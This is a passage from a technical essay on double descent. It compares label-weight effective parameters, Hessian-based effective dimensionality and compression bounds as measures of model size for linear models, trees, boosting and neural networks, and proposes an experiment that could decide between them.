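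The cost is considerable. Five output scales, 20 widths, three noise levels and ten starts make 3,000 training runs for each architecture, many of them long. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart, however:

| Result as feature learning increases | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The peak shrinks at every noise level, even at exact fit | Learning features flattens the peak |
| The peak moves to another width but keeps its height | Exact fitting causes the peak, whatever the features |
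| The peak shrinks only with clean labels | Learned features leave less of the target to act as noise |
| The peak shrinks only when training stops early | Ordinary training hides a peak that both kinds of model share |

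## Does the peak disappear when model size is measured differently?

The four views also disagree about how to measure model size. Nakkiran and colleagues plot test error against width. Curth and colleagues argue that the number of weights no longer measures a model's complexity once the model can fit its training data. When they plotted test error against an effective number of parameters instead, the peak disappeared for trees, boosting and linear regression.

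### Counting by label weights

The measure applies to any model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction for x = s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n

The label weights s₁(x), …, s_n(x) are not the weights that training adjusts. Each one is the share of a training label that goes into the prediction for x. The effective number of parameters is

n × the average, over a set of inputs x, of s₁(x)² + … + s_n(x)²

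The simplest case is nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k training examples closest to x. Those k labels each have weight 1/k and the rest have weight zero. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so the effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 for k = 1 and 100 for k = 100. A tree that sends x to a leaf with k examples also has n/k effective parameters at x. For any model that averages labels with nonnegative weights, the number is between 1 and n.

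With boosting, the effective number of parameters can exceed n, the number of training examples. In the earlier example with three corners of a square, the prediction for the fourth corner approaches y₁ + y₂ − y₃. The squared label weights add up to 3, and multiplying by the three examples gives 9 effective parameters.

For ordinary least squares with fewer features than examples, the measure averaged over the training inputs equals p, the number of features. Statisticians designed it to have this property and used it for predictions at the training inputs. Curth and colleagues extended it to new inputs, where its value can be very different.

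The effective number of parameters can be much larger at a new input than at the training inputs, as in the earlier two-example problem with feature values (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The model reproduces both training labels, so its prediction at each training input gives weight 1 to that input's label and weight 0 to the other, and the effective number of parameters is 2. At the new input (1, −1), the prediction is 21y₁ − 20y₂, so the effective number is 2 × (21² + 20²) = 1,682, although the model has only two parameters.

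The third feature from that example is 0 for the first training input and 1 for the second. If it is 0 for the new input, adding it changes the minimum-norm prediction to about 0.104y₁ − 0.100y₂. The effective number of parameters then drops to 0.04 for the new input but stays at 2 for the training inputs.

The same thing happens at any size. Past the threshold, a minimum-norm model returns each training input's own label, so the value on training inputs stays at n. On new inputs it falls as features are added. For independent normal features, the average value on new inputs follows from the variance formulas of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. It is np/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n²/(p − n − 1) above it. With 100 examples:

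| Features | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

On new inputs, the model with 1,000 features has about as many effective parameters as one with 10.

### How the curves fold

Curth and colleagues computed both values for the experiments in which, by their account, Belkin and colleagues had changed how the model grows partway along the curve. They used the task of telling zeros from other digits, because the full ten-class problem involves ten separate models, each with its own label weights. Before the change, the value on new inputs rose as the tree gained leaves, boosting gained rounds or the regression gained features. After the change, adding trees, boosted models or random features lowered the value and never raised it.

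They then plotted test error against the value on new inputs. The models from before the change formed the familiar U-shaped curve. The models that had formed the second descent moved left, among the smaller models, and the separate peak disappeared. The plots looked the same for house numbers and CIFAR-10.

These plots contain a family of U-shaped curves, not one curve through every model. To draw the others, Curth and colleagues kept the number of trees fixed and lowered the leaf limit, and did the equivalent for boosting and regression. With more trees, the curve was lower, further to the left and rose less steeply. The number of effective parameters alone therefore does not determine the test error, even in these experiments.

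The measure has some predictive use, because computing it requires new inputs but not their labels. Curth and colleagues trained single boosted models with six tree sizes and seven learning rates, and kept those that reached a squared training error below 0.0001 within 500 rounds. Among these, the model with the fewest effective parameters on new inputs had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that did not fit the training data this closely, which they picked using the test labels. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers one method on one kind of task.

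### Counting by curvature

A rival measure starts from the shape of the training loss. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a quantity that David MacKay had used in the 1990s to count how many directions in weight space the data determine. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the Hessian, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

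effective dimensionality = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its λ is much larger than the positive constant z, and almost nothing if its λ is much smaller. The calculation needs only the trained weights and the training data.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Test loss fell, rose and fell again, and effective dimensionality followed test loss closely among the networks with low training loss. They also tested small networks on a two-spirals toy problem, where they could compute every eigenvalue. Test loss and effective dimensionality both had a peak when they varied depth, but not when they varied width.

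In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson compares the ResNet-18 with a linear model whose effective dimensionality also rises and then falls, and offers one explanation for both. Past the threshold, many weight settings fit the data. As the model grows, the flat ones among these, where the loss hardly changes if the weights move, take up more of the space, so training is more likely to find one.

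Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot fall in linear regression without a penalty. In that setting, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are the squared singular values of the feature matrix, and each adds 1 to the effective dimensionality as z shrinks to zero. The total is therefore the smaller of n and p, so it stays at n past the threshold, as their own measure does on training inputs.

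Even with a larger z, effective dimensionality cannot fall past the threshold, because adding a feature to the same examples cannot lower any singular value, and so cannot lower any term in the sum. In the two-example problem with z = 0.01, it rises from 1.19 with two features to 1.97 with three, although the third feature makes the prediction far more stable. The peak in least squares comes from directions with very small singular values, which effective dimensionality leaves out.

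This makes the falling curve in the linear model hard to interpret. That experiment used 200 examples, 20 features that each equalled the label plus noise, and a growing number of pure-noise features. Wilson attributes the fall to the signal spreading over more weights, so that the data determine each one less strongly. But adding features does not shrink the eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues do not give the value of z for this run, and no fixed value would produce the fall.

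The objection does not carry over directly to networks, because training changes their curvature, but the evidence for networks has other limits. Maddox and colleagues estimated the sum from about 100 of the largest eigenvalues, so their estimate could not exceed that number at any width. They calculated correlations only for networks with training loss below 0.1, which leaves out the first descent. Within that group, any quantity that falls steadily with width will correlate with test loss. The effective dimensionality and the logarithm of a path norm both had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the correlation was 0.96 for the logarithm of the path norm and 0.88 for the effective dimensionality. They had added the logarithm after finding that the plain path norm did poorly, so its success is partly hindsight.

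Effective dimensionality also depends on how the model is parameterised. Take the network f = a × w × x with one training example, x = 1 and label 1. The weights a = 1 and w = 1 fit the example and give the same predictions everywhere as a = 0.1 and w = 10. With squared loss, the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + w², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation, which excludes comparing a network with a random-feature model. The measure can't be applied to trees, because they have no differentiable loss from which to compute curvature.

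### Counting by compressed size

Wilson also describes a measure that does apply to any model, the number of bits C needed to store it after compression. If the coding scheme is fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a classifier fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits). With δ = 0.05, its test error is at most 24%. At 2,000 bytes, the limit is 33%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger network can have a lower limit if it compresses to a smaller file. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites results by Lotfi and colleagues in which larger networks compressed to smaller files and had lower limits during the second descent.

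The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the true error can be far below it. The best bound that Wilson mentions for CIFAR-10 is 16.6%, for a network with millions of weights. A bound that loose could fall while the true error rose, so the error could peak without the bound predicting it.

### Extending label weights to networks

Curth and colleagues left deep networks aside because a trained network is not obviously a weighted sum of labels. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) showed how to write it as one. They write the final prediction as the starting prediction plus the change made by each training step. If each step is small, the change is close to linear in the weights and, for squared loss, proportional to the gaps between the labels and the current predictions.

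The one-neuron network from the first section shows a single step. It has w = (0.6, −0.8) and a = 1, and it predicts 0.4 for the input (2, 1), whose label is 2. The derivatives of the output with respect to its three weights are 0.4, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5.16. A step of size 0.1 therefore changes the prediction by about 0.1 × 5.16 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.83, which gives 1.23. Rearranging the terms gives

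new prediction ≈ 0.516 × label + 0.484 × starting prediction

so the label weight after one step is 0.516. The exact prediction is 1.277, an error of 0.05. With a step of 0.01, the error is only 0.0005.

Each later step uses the derivatives at the weights reached by the previous step. The sum of these step-by-step approximations therefore captures changes in the features, which the lazy approximation misses because it keeps the derivatives from the start of training. On a three-layer network trained to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, Jeffares and colleagues found that the sum was orders of magnitude more accurate than the lazy approximation when steps were small. The sum also matched the network's accuracy throughout training.

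They then repeated an experiment from Belkin and colleagues, training networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 5,000 neurons on 1,000 small greyscale pictures of cats and dogs. Test error showed double descent. The effective number of parameters on training inputs rose with width throughout, but on new inputs it fell once the networks had passed the threshold. So label weights behave in a trained network much as they do in linear regression, even though the features change.

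On the digits 3 and 5 with correct labels, test error fell steadily with width, without a peak. With 20% label noise the peak appeared, and past it the measured model sizes on new and training inputs again diverged. The pattern also appeared over training time in a regression task poorly suited to the network. Test error rose before it fell, and the measured size was at first larger on new inputs than on training inputs and later smaller.

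Gradient boosting has the same form. Each round adds a weighted sum of the current errors, so Jeffares and colleagues could compare boosted trees with networks term by term. A single tree's weights on the errors are positive and add up to one for any input, whereas a network's weights have no such limit and can become very large for unusual inputs. On four tabular datasets, the network fell further behind the boosted trees as they added more unusual inputs to the test set.

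Label weights can thus describe fixed-feature models, trees and networks with one formula, which effective dimensionality cannot do. However, computing them is slow because it requires the derivatives for every training and test example at every step. One set of widths took about 36 hours for networks with a single hidden layer. The derivation also assumes squared loss and one output, and Jeffares and colleagues did not apply the measure to the ten-class ResNets and the translation networks in which Nakkiran and colleagues found their peaks.

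### Explanation or restatement

In linear regression, the effective number of parameters is the variance in other units. Label noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of squared label weights to the variance of a prediction, so

effective number of parameters = n × variance / σ²

This number is a component of test error. If variance causes the peak, the models at the peak must therefore end up at the far right of the new axis. The peak would disappear from the middle of the plot whatever caused the variance, so its disappearance is not independent evidence about the cause.

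The new axis also does not measure bias. The table again uses Belkin, Hsu and Xu's case of 40 examples and 100 features. The features enter the model either in random order or with the most useful first.

| Features used | Effective parameters, new inputs | Test error, random order | Test error, most useful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 60 | 84 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
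| 100 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The effective number of parameters depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for both feature orders. It is nearly equal for the models with 14 and 100 features, at 22 and 27. The larger model has half the error of the smaller one when the features are in random order, but more than five times the error when the most useful features come first. In both orders, the errors on the two sides of the threshold lie on separate branches and do not form a single U-shaped curve.

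This matters most for models that learn their features. If feature learning helps a model learn more of the target, it has much the same effect as moving from the random order towards the useful one, and the measure does not reflect that change.

For trees and networks, the measure is not simply the variance, because the label weights depend on the labels. For trees, Curth and colleagues therefore prefer to interpret n divided by the effective number of parameters as an effective number of neighbours. Jeffares and colleagues note the same dependence in networks. The measure also ignores a separate term in their formula for the starting weights. This omission matters because Geiger, Petrini and Wyart found that averaging over starting weights removed the peak when labels were clean.

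Still, the measure gives information that the error curve doesn't. In a fixed-feature model, the label weights depend only on the inputs, so one can compute them and locate the peak before seeing any labels. A network or boosted model has to be trained first, but the measure doesn't require test labels. Its falling value on new inputs also shows that a larger model doesn't have to fit a more complicated function.

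The practical problem remains, because people choose the width of a network and not its effective number of parameters.

### A test that would decide

A measure explains the peak if researchers can fix its definition and a rule for turning it into an error before they see any test labels, and if the rule then predicts peaks in both kinds of model. For label weights, a natural rule is that label noise adds σ²/n times the effective number of parameters to the squared error. Experimenters know the noise variance σ² when they corrupt the labels at random themselves. They can check the prediction by training the same network on many fresh draws of the noise and measuring how much its outputs vary.

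The comparison should cover a random-feature model, a network that trains all its layers, and a boosted model that grows along a single axis, as in Kanoh's sweep over split borders. Each sweep should cross the threshold. If the predicted and measured variance agree for the random-feature model but not for the network, the gap would show how much the labels affect the network through its features. If they agree for all three, the same measure of model size works for both fixed and learned features, at least for the part of the peak caused by label noise.

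The rule must also predict when there is no peak. Clean images of the digits 3 and 5 can test this, because test error there falls steadily. The ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-10 can too, since they showed only a plateau, but they would need a version of the measure for ten outputs. The measure should also predict the peak better than the simpler method of recording where training error reaches zero, which already locates the peak in many networks without any label weights.
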